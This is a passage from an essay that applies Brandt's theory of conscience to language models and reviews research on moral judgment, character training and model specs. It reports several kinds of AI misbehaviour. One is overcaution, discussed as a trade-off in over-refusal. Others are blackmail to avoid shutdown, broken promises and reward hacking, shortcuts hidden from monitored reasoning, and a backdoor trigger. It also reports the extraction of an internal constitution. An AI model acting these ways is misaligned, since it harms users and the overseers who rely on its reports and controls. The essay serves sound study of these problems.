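| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.9 | 71.1 | 11.5 | 12.5 |

On factual questions, the models changed their answers more often when the change was an improvement. On moral questions, whether the change was an improvement made almost no difference, and Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. Asking the models to reason first made them yield more to both good and bad pressure, while telling them to ignore outside opinion made them yield less to both.

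This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. Before any pressure, the models gave the benchmark's moral answer 50.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. If a model's moral views are unrelated to the benchmark's, a remark supporting the benchmark's answer is as likely to fit its views as a remark opposing it, so the two rates would be the same even for a model with consistent views of its own. GPT-4o's chance-level score on questions about everyday morality is also surprising, and the questions or the researchers' adaptation of them may be flawed.

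In the study, many models gave up moral answers because of a bare appeal to authority or popularity. Even when highly confident at first, they gave up 41.2 percent of their correct moral answers, compared with 19.3 percent of their correct factual ones. But a low rate isn't a sure sign of conviction. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, rarely changed its moral answers but gave up most of its correct factual ones, and it is unlikely to have had unusually deep moral principles. Most of the nine models are also well behind current ones, and none had to act on its answer. As Huckleberry Finn shows, what someone would say is wrong can differ a good deal from what he is prepared to do.

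### Noticing, admitting and repairing

Harman claims that a person can be moral without feeling the pain of guilt. If he is right, a model that noticed its own violations, admitted them, repaired the damage and did better afterward would have most of the benefits of guilt.

Researchers have found noticing moral problems the easiest part to work on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, worry that models often reject a remark because it contains an offensive word, without recognizing what is wrong with it. A model may object to a call to shoot immigrants but accept a suggestion that people donate a boat so that the immigrants can go home. They trained small models to identify the actions a remark implies and their consequences, connect these to a moral value such as care or fairness, judge the remark, and then decide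 which part to change. They report that this produced better corrections than the alternatives they tried, on tests involving social bias, abusive language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The models in that study corrected replies that the researchers supplied, so their skill is closer to disapproval than to guilt. Many people notice other people's failings more readily than their own. A counterpart of guilt would require the model to correct its own conduct, including conduct that had earned it a high score.

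OpenAI has trained a model to follow its answer with a "confession", a separate report on whether it broke any of its instructions. The grader rewards the confession only for honesty, regardless of how well the answer scored. This separation is sensible, because a model that lost points for admitting violations would learn not to report them. It also means that a model could confess every time and still go on breaking its instructions. Similarly, a boy whose parents only ever thanked him for admitting that he broke a window might become more honest without becoming more careful. These confessions give other people information that guilt often gives them, but they don't by themselves supply the motive to do better.

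An internal state that changed a model's conduct would be stronger evidence. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses work by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts, such as fear, and occur across many contexts. Similar emotions had similar patterns. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the patterns, the model changed how often it cheated for reward, resorted to blackmail or flattered users. They call these patterns functional emotions, meaning that the patterns influence behavior in some of the ways human emotions do, whether or not the model feels anything.

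So emotion concepts in a model can affect its conduct, which makes a functional counterpart of guilt possible but doesn't show that Claude has one. A model needs a concept of guilt to write about Lady Macbeth, and that concept could influence its words without being a response to anything the model had done. Zare notes that the patterns for a speaker's emotions overlap with those for the emotions of characters in stories. To find guilt, researchers would have to show that a pattern is more active when the model breaks a rule than when it reads about someone else breaking one, and that suppressing the pattern makes the model less likely to admit what it did or repair the damage.

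Brandt's definition suggests another check, because it implies that guilt should depend on whether there is an excuse. Suppose a model deletes a customer's only copy of a file. In one case, the customer had told it that there was a backup. In another, it had seen a warning that there was none and went ahead to save time. If it apologizes in exactly the same way in both cases, it has probably learned to apologize when customers are upset. If it explains the mistake in the first case and treats the second as a fault it needs to put right, it is responding to whether it had an excuse, which is much closer to what guilt is about.

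Brandt valued guilt for its effect on future motivation. In a person, guilt prompts both immediate care and lasting improvement. A model that admits a fault may be more careful for the rest of the conversation, but conversations don't normally change a model's weights, so it starts the next one with the same dispositions. For most models, lasting improvement depends on whether the developer uses the episode in further training.

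### Judging what others do

A model's counterpart to disapproval would be an internal response to a kind of conduct, and that response would affect how the model treats the person or program responsible. The ability to classify an act as wrong is not enough. The model might, for example, refuse to keep helping a user who turns out to be cheating a customer, or object when another model proposes to hide a mistake.

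Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral categories inside 14 models. These were seven models, each in its original form after pre-training and again after further training to follow instructions. At any point in its calculation, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists while a model processed short descriptions of wrongdoing, and took averages:

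Direction for care = (average state for violations of care) − (average state for other violations)

The researchers did the same for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They included breaches of social convention for comparison, much as Brandt separated morals from etiquette. Then they checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had already sorted by moral topic. The directions separated the posts broadly in line with the human labels. When the researchers added one of the directions to a model's internal state, its answers to moral questions shifted predictably.

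These models therefore have something more organized than a list of offensive words, and it influences their moral judgments. But the categories were already present after pre-training, before developers trained the models to behave in any particular way. A burglar can recognize a burglary without disapproving of it. Disapproval would require these categories, and further training changed some of them, but the study doesn't show that the models object to what they recognize.

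Brandt also wanted to know how strong each attitude is compared with the others. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas in which a person could do some good by breaking a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The researchers made small changes to the dilemmas: they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. They put each version to 22 models, 60 times per model, with different wordings and orders of the answers.

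Most models usually kept to the rule in the original dilemmas. Nearly all of them became more willing to break it after the changes, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had been reluctant shifted about as much as the others. The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when family was involved, by about 12 points, and least when the benefits were spelled out, by about 8. On average, the models shifted most when the benefits were spelled out and least when family was involved.

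Brandt would expect some shifting from a good conscience, in which competing motives have different strengths. He could hardly object to vivid description itself, since cognitive psychotherapy depends on it. But he wanted people to consider all the relevant facts vividly, and the added sentences described only the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. Mentioning the gang leader's children might have shifted the answers back.

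The dilemmas also measure disapproval only indirectly, because they are about what the model would do. When the hostages are "your family", a model has to answer for an imaginary human being, because it has no family. It would be more useful to test how a model responds to the conduct of people and programs it actually deals with. Broad's example of a friend who does him a favor that disadvantages someone else suggests an experiment. Researchers could let a model discover in one trial that another program has deceived a competitor of the model's user, and in a separate trial that the program has deceived the user. A model that objected only in the second case would be taking its user's side. If it objected about equally in both, it would be responding to deception as a kind of act, as Brandt's definition requires.

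### A conscience, a role, or neither?

People who agree about all these findings can still disagree about whether they amount to conscience. That question is separate from whether a model feels anything. Zare distinguishes what a state is like for whoever has it, what it causes, and how it relates to other states, and warns that evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others. A model could have a working conscience without feeling anything, or it could, as some people apparently do, have feelings but no conscience.

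The most generous view is that suitable dispositions would be a conscience in the functional sense. If a model kept its promises regardless of what its graders and users favored or what role it was playing, repaired its own failures and objected to other people's, then anyone dealing with it would have what the boy needed from the householder. The motives could count as conscience even if developers had instilled them with rewards, since parents do much the same. The model would not need a conscience about everything. Like a person, it might have strong scruples in one area and weak ones in another, and be very reluctant to help with a poisoning but hardly reluctant to hide a shortcut in its code.

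This seems the right way to apply Brandt's definition if we allow guilt without pain, but the evidence doesn't yet show that any model meets the standard it sets. The late version of o3 clearly failed it on promises. Training for good traits produced behavior that either a conscience or a wish to please graders would explain. The evidence on guilt and disapproval is mostly about abilities a model would need, such as recognizing a wrong, and less about whether the model applies them to itself or to the people it works with.

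Others think a model plays a character. Pre-training teaches it to continue text by many kinds of writers, and further training makes it continue in the voice of one helpful, honest assistant. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats a model's motivations in roughly this way, as high-level features that it uses to simulate personas and that influence its choice of words. On this view, the honesty belongs to the assistant character, as jealousy belongs to Othello. Zare cites some support for this view. One group of researchers found that the relative importance of the values a model expressed became less stable as conversations got longer. Another found that they could turn character traits up or down by adjusting identifiable patterns inside a model.

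The second finding is weaker than it looks, because alcohol and brain injuries also change people's characters without showing that those characters were an act. Playing an honest man differs from being one in how the man behaves when he isn't performing. If someone played the part at home, at work and alone with other people's money for forty years, his neighbors could rely on him as much as on anybody. By Brandt's definition, he would have the motive as soon as he wanted to act that way for its own sake. So portraying a character is compatible with having a functional conscience. The worry is that something other than the character controls when the portrayal ends. The late version of o3 seems to have had something of that sort, since it made a promise in the voice of a cooperative assistant and then broke it to satisfy the grader.

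Zare herself thinks that current models lack the kind of organization that character requires. She accepts that emotion concepts in them are organized and affect behavior, but follows Aristotle in distinguishing someone who merely acts well from someone whose feelings, judgment and habits all support acting well. She thinks that character in this sense needs three things:

- The agent must have something at stake, such as a body or a power supply that it has to look after.
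- Its past must shape it, so that what it did and what happened to it change how it responds later.
- It must have a stable model of itself that ties this history to its values, so that the values don't change with the next instruction.

Someone might object to the first condition that a written message about a low battery could affect a model in all the ways a low battery affects a robot. Zare answers that a model can ignore the message, or another message can contradict it, whereas a robot can't ignore an empty battery. She accepts that text would be enough if it constrained the system in the same way. This is a good answer about fear, and perhaps about emotions in general, but it is much less clear that a conscience needs such a constraint. Brandt's householder can want to keep his promise without having anything of his own at risk. Zare also points out that a machine with a stake in its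 own survival could be dangerous.

Brandt would share her requirement of stable values. She says a value should keep influencing what an agent does when nobody is there to approve and when the surface details change, which is nearly the same test as taking away the inspector. On this point, she disagrees with the generous view mostly about whether models pass that test.

The condition about the past is more complicated. A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so whatever motives it has are more stable than a person's. But without added memory, it retains nothing of what it did in earlier conversations. Stable weights are enough for motives and disapproval, but guilt also requires memory of the act. A model can therefore have a lasting reluctance to break promises without being able to regret a particular one it broke last week.

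Developers can give a model a log of its earlier work. Zare thinks that looking something up in a log isn't the same as remembering it, and asks whether the log changes what the model later expects and values or just gives it more text to read. Brandt might have required less for a conscience. Suppose the householder lost his memory and then found a note in his diary that he had never paid the boy for mowing the lawn. If the note bothered him and he went to find the boy and pay him, we wouldn't say he lacked a conscience just because he couldn't remember the mowing.

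## Teaching costs and publicity when the learner is a language model

Brandt concluded from the way people acquire a conscience that the best moral code can't be too hard to teach, and that a code taught to everyone will be public. Both conclusions rest on facts about children and parents, and a language model is a very different learner. Its developer can write down the whole code first and then train the model in private.

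### From a document to a disposition

In Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Claude Why*, researchers at Anthropic describe how they turn Claude's constitution into conduct:

1. Existing models write a large number of documents about the constitution, and stories in which an AI acts as it recommends. The developers train the new model on these as if they were more of the text it read in pre-training.
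2. They fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant handles hard questions well and explains its answers.
3. They put it through reinforcement learning in a wide variety of settings.

The documents are meant to teach the model what the constitution contains. When the researchers turned the same material into questions and answers, the model learned the facts less well. They suspect that a model learns most of what it knows from documents, and that training it to answer questions about something unfamiliar may instead teach it that the assistant makes things up.

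To see whether any of this affects conduct, they used tests that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, a model working through a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other tests offer a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. This table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait after different kinds of extra training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

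| Extra training | Took the bait, in percent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An assistant declines similar bait (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 3 |
| Nearly three times as much of that | about 1 |
| An assistant advises users about their own dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1 |
| The same advice, before a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19 |

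Ten thousand examples of good behavior alone improved the assistant's conduct only a little. Examples that also gave reasons improved it much more. In the most efficient training, the assistant only advised other people about their dilemmas, yet it then behaved better when it was tempted itself, so its words and conduct changed together, unlike Huckleberry Finn's.

Hoffman could only observe that children whose mothers explained things tended to have stronger consciences. Kutasov and colleagues controlled what each copy of a model learned, so their evidence about cause is better than anything we have about families. But it doesn't quite isolate the effect of reasons, because the final rewrite may have improved the advice as well as the explanations, and the examples with more reasoning could have differed in other ways.

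A model might memorize the constitution without changing how it behaves. Among the experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better were also less likely to blackmail anyone, which suggests that they learned more than the words. But even the best mixture of documents and stories did not eliminate blackmail, which fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. The models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so part of its good conduct seems to have depended on the name.

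The same methods can instil a bad character, which is consistent with Brandt's definition of conscience, since it allows a conscience to have any content. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote short constitutions for eleven personas, including a caring one and a malevolent one. They had a stronger model answer questions in character and trained smaller models to favour those answers over their own. They then trained the smaller models on reflections those models had written about their new character. It was harder to talk the models out of these characters than out of characters set up by an instruction.

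Brandt's reliance on conditioning fits language models less well. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-related properties of the company's Gemini models come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from reinforcement learning, the stage most like conditioning. They warn that this may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

### What becomes cheap

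Three million tokens is about as much text as 25 novels, which is very little text for training a model. Each child has to learn the moral code separately, but once a model has been trained successfully, the developer can copy its weights for every user. A new model has to learn the code again, but the developer can reuse the training documents.

We can redo the comparison for the rule about promises, to which we added five exceptions one at a time. The best version for people had three exceptions. Suppose now that a model applies the rule and that learning an exception costs nothing, while the other invented figures stay the same.

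| Latest exception added | Total for people | Total if learning is free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Someone would be in serious danger | 135 | 137 |
| Threats or lies produced the promise | 145 | 150 |
| The other side broke the bargain | 148 | 157 |
| Keeping the promise has become much harder | 145 | 159 |
| A secret breach would do slightly more good | 118 | 138 |

The fourth exception now belongs in the rule, but the fifth should still be left out because it would lead to misuse and lost trust. The rule therefore doesn't become "do whatever does the most good". Brandt's argument for a simple code loses one of its reasons and depends more on the others.

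The temptations to misuse an exception may be stronger for a model than for a person. A householder misuses an exception when he is short of money, while the late version of o3 readily broke its promises when it thought a grader wanted the task finished. Users will also lie about the circumstances to trigger an exception, and a lie that works on one copy of a model will usually work on all of them. If this raised the harm from misuse of the fourth exception from 10 units to 13, that exception would again be left out of the code.

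Explicit rules also have an advantage unrelated to learning. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere, and that specific guidance makes its behavior easier to predict. The company also argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs between values to make. Someone must therefore choose the code, even for a model that could learn any code.

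### What stays expensive

In Brandt's calculation of a moral code's benefits and burdens, the people who have the conscience bear much of the burden, through guilt and lost freedom. When a language model has the conscience, its users bear most of the loss of freedom. Whether guilt is also a burden depends on whether a model can suffer, which nobody knows.

Users are worse off when an aversion spreads too far and the model refuses harmless requests. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model about poisons, and ten of them mean to use one. With a mild reluctance, the model turns away six of the ten and 100 innocent people. With a strong reluctance, it turns away nine and 2,000 innocent people. If stopping a would-be poisoner is worth 500 units on average and a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm, the mild reluctance is better, by 2,900 units to 2,500. If stopping one is worth 5,000 units, the strong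 reluctance is better, by 43,000 to 29,900. As with people, the best strength depends on what is at stake, so a model that is as reluctant about every sensitive subject as it is about poisons will refuse too many harmless requests.

Training a model to have a certain character might also make it worse at other things. Maiya and colleagues found little or no loss on standard tests of ability, though their models were small.

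The effort of checking is much harder to reduce. A parent sees a child in many situations over years, whereas a developer may release a model to millions of people within months. Training a model to pass a test it failed is the obvious fix, but it can make the test useless. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on scenarios like their own, it misbehaved less often when tempted but did no better on a broader audit. The training had made the problem harder to detect with those scenarios while leaving much of it in place.

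A model can memorize a hundred rules as easily as twenty, but a longer code takes much more work to test, because somebody has to find out what the model does when two rules conflict. Twenty rules can conflict in 190 pairs, and a hundred rules in 4,950. OpenAI has released test scenarios that aim to cover as many statements as possible in its Model Spec, its counterpart to a constitution, with a few examples each. That is a sensible start, but a few examples per statement can't reveal much about how the model handles combinations of statements.

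### One bad lesson can change a model's whole character

Sam's unease about hitting spread to biting. In a model, dispositions can spread a good deal further.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained no discussion of morality. The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, for instance because they recommended enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

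Surface similarity can't explain this spread, because bad code doesn't look much like tyranny. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant wrote the same code, but the model's wider behavior stayed normal. Without such requests, the model apparently learned the character of someone who would slip a security hole into a stranger's program, and that character spread to its other behavior.

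Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that is otherwise strongest for text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior, so this kind of damage takes little training to repair once someone notices it. But it can be hard to notice. Betley and colleagues also produced a model that seemed normal unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt.

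These models learned from examples that researchers had deliberately made bad. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that something similar can happen when a model learns to cheat in real training environments. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive and sabotage. When it was given code for safety research to work on, it tried to undermine the code in 12 percent of attempts.

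The most effective remedies were training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as ever, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. Trianosky had worried that teaching people a permission would weaken their other moral motives. In this experiment a permission protected them, presumably because doing what the instructions allow is no sign of bad character. This doesn't refute Trianosky, who was comparing a permission with a prohibition that people would otherwise obey. The model was going to cheat either way, so the permission changed only what it learned about itself from cheating.

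Spill-over can also be useful. The stories in which an AI behaved well reduced blackmail even though they weren't about it. Spill-over therefore gives developers their own reason to prefer some codes to others. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic considers a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional problem. If Claude had to follow the rule even when it didn't help the person, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. For a model, it seems to matter more that the parts of a code make sense together than that the code is short, so a hundred rules that a decent person could explain may be safer to teach than ten that look arbitrary.

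### Punishing the wrong thing

Developers can also teach something quite different from what they intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally did this in one training run. Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task, but the penalty also applied to what the model wrote when reasoning before it answered.

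Mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

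The run was small and didn't feed into any product. The 61 percent figure is based on word counts, so it would also have fallen if the model had simply become briefer about its shortcuts. The explanation is still convincing, because in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Google's model learned to stop stating a motive in its reasoning when it was penalized for doing so, much as a child who is scolded for saying he is tempted to hit someone learns to stop saying it. The penalty doesn't change the motive, and it removes the easiest way to detect it. Its main drawback is therefore that it makes checking harder, when checking was already the hard part of teaching. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

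Kutasov and colleagues don't think better documents would prevent this. They say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. What a model learns from a well-written constitution has to compete with what it learns from the behavior graders actually reward.

### Teaching in private

The premise that a code has to be taught in the open largely holds for a town but fails for language models. A developer can write a constitution, have one model turn it into documents, and train another model on them without showing the constitution to anyone outside the company.

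The premise about disapproval doesn't replace it, because that premise concerns only those whom a rule governs, in this case the model. Users, like the guild's customers, are not governed by the rules. If a developer ought to publish its constitution, the reason has to be that users and the public need to know what is in it.

A developer who relied on secrecy would still have trouble maintaining it. The town's doctors had to worry about whether any of twenty people would talk. A company might trust its staff, but the model has also learned the code, and it talks to every user. In late 2025, before Anthropic published its current constitution, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of an internal version, and Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, confirmed that the document was real. If only one conversation in a million would draw out a secret rule, the chance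 that it would stay secret through ten million conversations would be about 1 in 22,000.

A model that learned only from examples would have no text of its rules to recite. People might still infer the rules from its behavior, as they could with the quarry, but only if the rules apply often enough to reveal a pattern. The model with the hidden trigger shows that a disposition can go unnoticed in ordinary use.

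The best teaching methods work against secrecy to some extent. A developer who wanted its model to favor the company's own products could train it on examples without reasons, but the evidence from Claude suggests this is a weaker way to teach a principle. It could give the true reason, which the model might repeat to a customer. Or it could make up a false reason, like the founders who told their town that God punishes promise-breakers. All three are possible, and a narrow bias probably needs no reasons. So Brandt's second result holds only as a tendency, and the case for publicity must rest mostly on assurance.

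### What people need to know

A published constitution can tell users the rules and the reasons for them, but it can't show that the model holds them.

Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from the Spec, including that a model can behave well in training "for unintended reasons". To give users real assurance, developers also have to publish their test results, including the bad ones. The figures on blackmail, for example, give users evidence of how models behave that they couldn't get from a constitution.

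Publishing the text is still useful. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, points out that publication lets people argue about how a model should behave, ask for changes, and tell whether a strange answer was intended. This revives the argument from disapproval in a different form. People can't usefully complain that a model has broken its code unless they know what the code is, and at present much of the pressure on a developer to correct a model comes from such complaints.

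### Two published codes

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, mostly explains considerations for Claude to weigh, but it also lists a few things Claude must never do. Anthropic gives its reasons even for these, because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with" them. It hopes Claude will understand the considerations well enough to work out for itself any rule the company might write. Anthropic believes that explaining its intentions makes training more likely to produce good values, and the experiments with reasons support this.

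OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that its models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised spec organizes its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style rules, which fits the idea that a capable model needs fewer of them.

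Anthropic addresses much of the explanation in its document to Claude, while OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Spec is mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers. The Spec gives each rule a level of authority, so a user can look up which behavior nobody can change, which a developer or user can change by asking, and which the model may adjust on its own. OpenAI says it relies on this chain of command because a model that obeyed only the instructions it judged good for society would put the company in charge of morality on a very large scale.

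Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic has widened, with OpenAI relying on principles of action and Anthropic on character. He regrets that OpenAI dropped "love humanity" and "be curious" along with the guidance on style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases.

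OpenAI's approach provides more assurance, because it is easier to check an answer against a rule with a stated level of authority than against a description of good judgment. Anthropic explains more about why Claude should act as it does, which helps readers predict its behavior in cases that no rule covers, provided that Claude really has learned the reasons. Mowshowitz's complaint also matters here, because a public rule gives little assurance if nobody can tell how it applies when the answer isn't obvious.

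### What could reasonably stay unpublished

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes everything. OpenAI leaves out training methods and some internal policy distinctions. It says in the October 2025 *Model Spec* that the public text may lack some details but is "fully consistent" with the behavior OpenAI intends. Anthropic may also give Claude narrower guidelines, for example on recognizing particular tricks for getting around its safeguards.

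The best case for secrecy concerns people who would use the details to do harm. In the example about poisons, a strong reluctance stopped nine of the ten would-be poisoners. Suppose the developer published exactly which questions the model refuses, and four of those nine then found a wording that works. Suppose the 9,990 innocent people each gained 1 unit from knowing in advance what they could ask. If stopping a poisoner is worth 5,000 units, publication loses 20,000 units and gains 9,990, so the developer should keep the list private. If it is worth only 500, publication loses 2,000, so the developer should publish. This reasoning resembles Sidgwick's, but it requires much less secrecy than he was prepared to accept. The developer can still announce that its model won't help anyone poison people, because a poisoner learns little from that.

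Tests are also good candidates for secrecy. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pre-training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so that the models couldn't recognize it. If a developer published every test, its results would soon measure how familiar its models were with the tests. Brandt could accept secret tests with little difficulty, because a test isn't part of the code, and the developer could still tell everyone that it tests its models.

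These arguments support withholding details of how a public rule applies, but not having a hidden rule that contradicts a public one. When OpenAI released an earlier version of the Spec, it said it intended one section to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. A company that follows this approach can hide the exact boundary of a refusal but not the kind of reason behind it. Users can still rely on the published code, even though they can't predict every answer from it.

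The arguments for keeping guidance secret are weakest when the guidance serves the developer at the user's expense. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimizing ChatGPT's answers for the benefit of users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. A secret instruction to do otherwise would work only while users kept trusting answers that no longer deserved trust. Users can't rule out such an instruction by reading what a company publishes, so someone outside the company would have to read the unpublished guidance and test the model for habits not described in any guidance, published or not.
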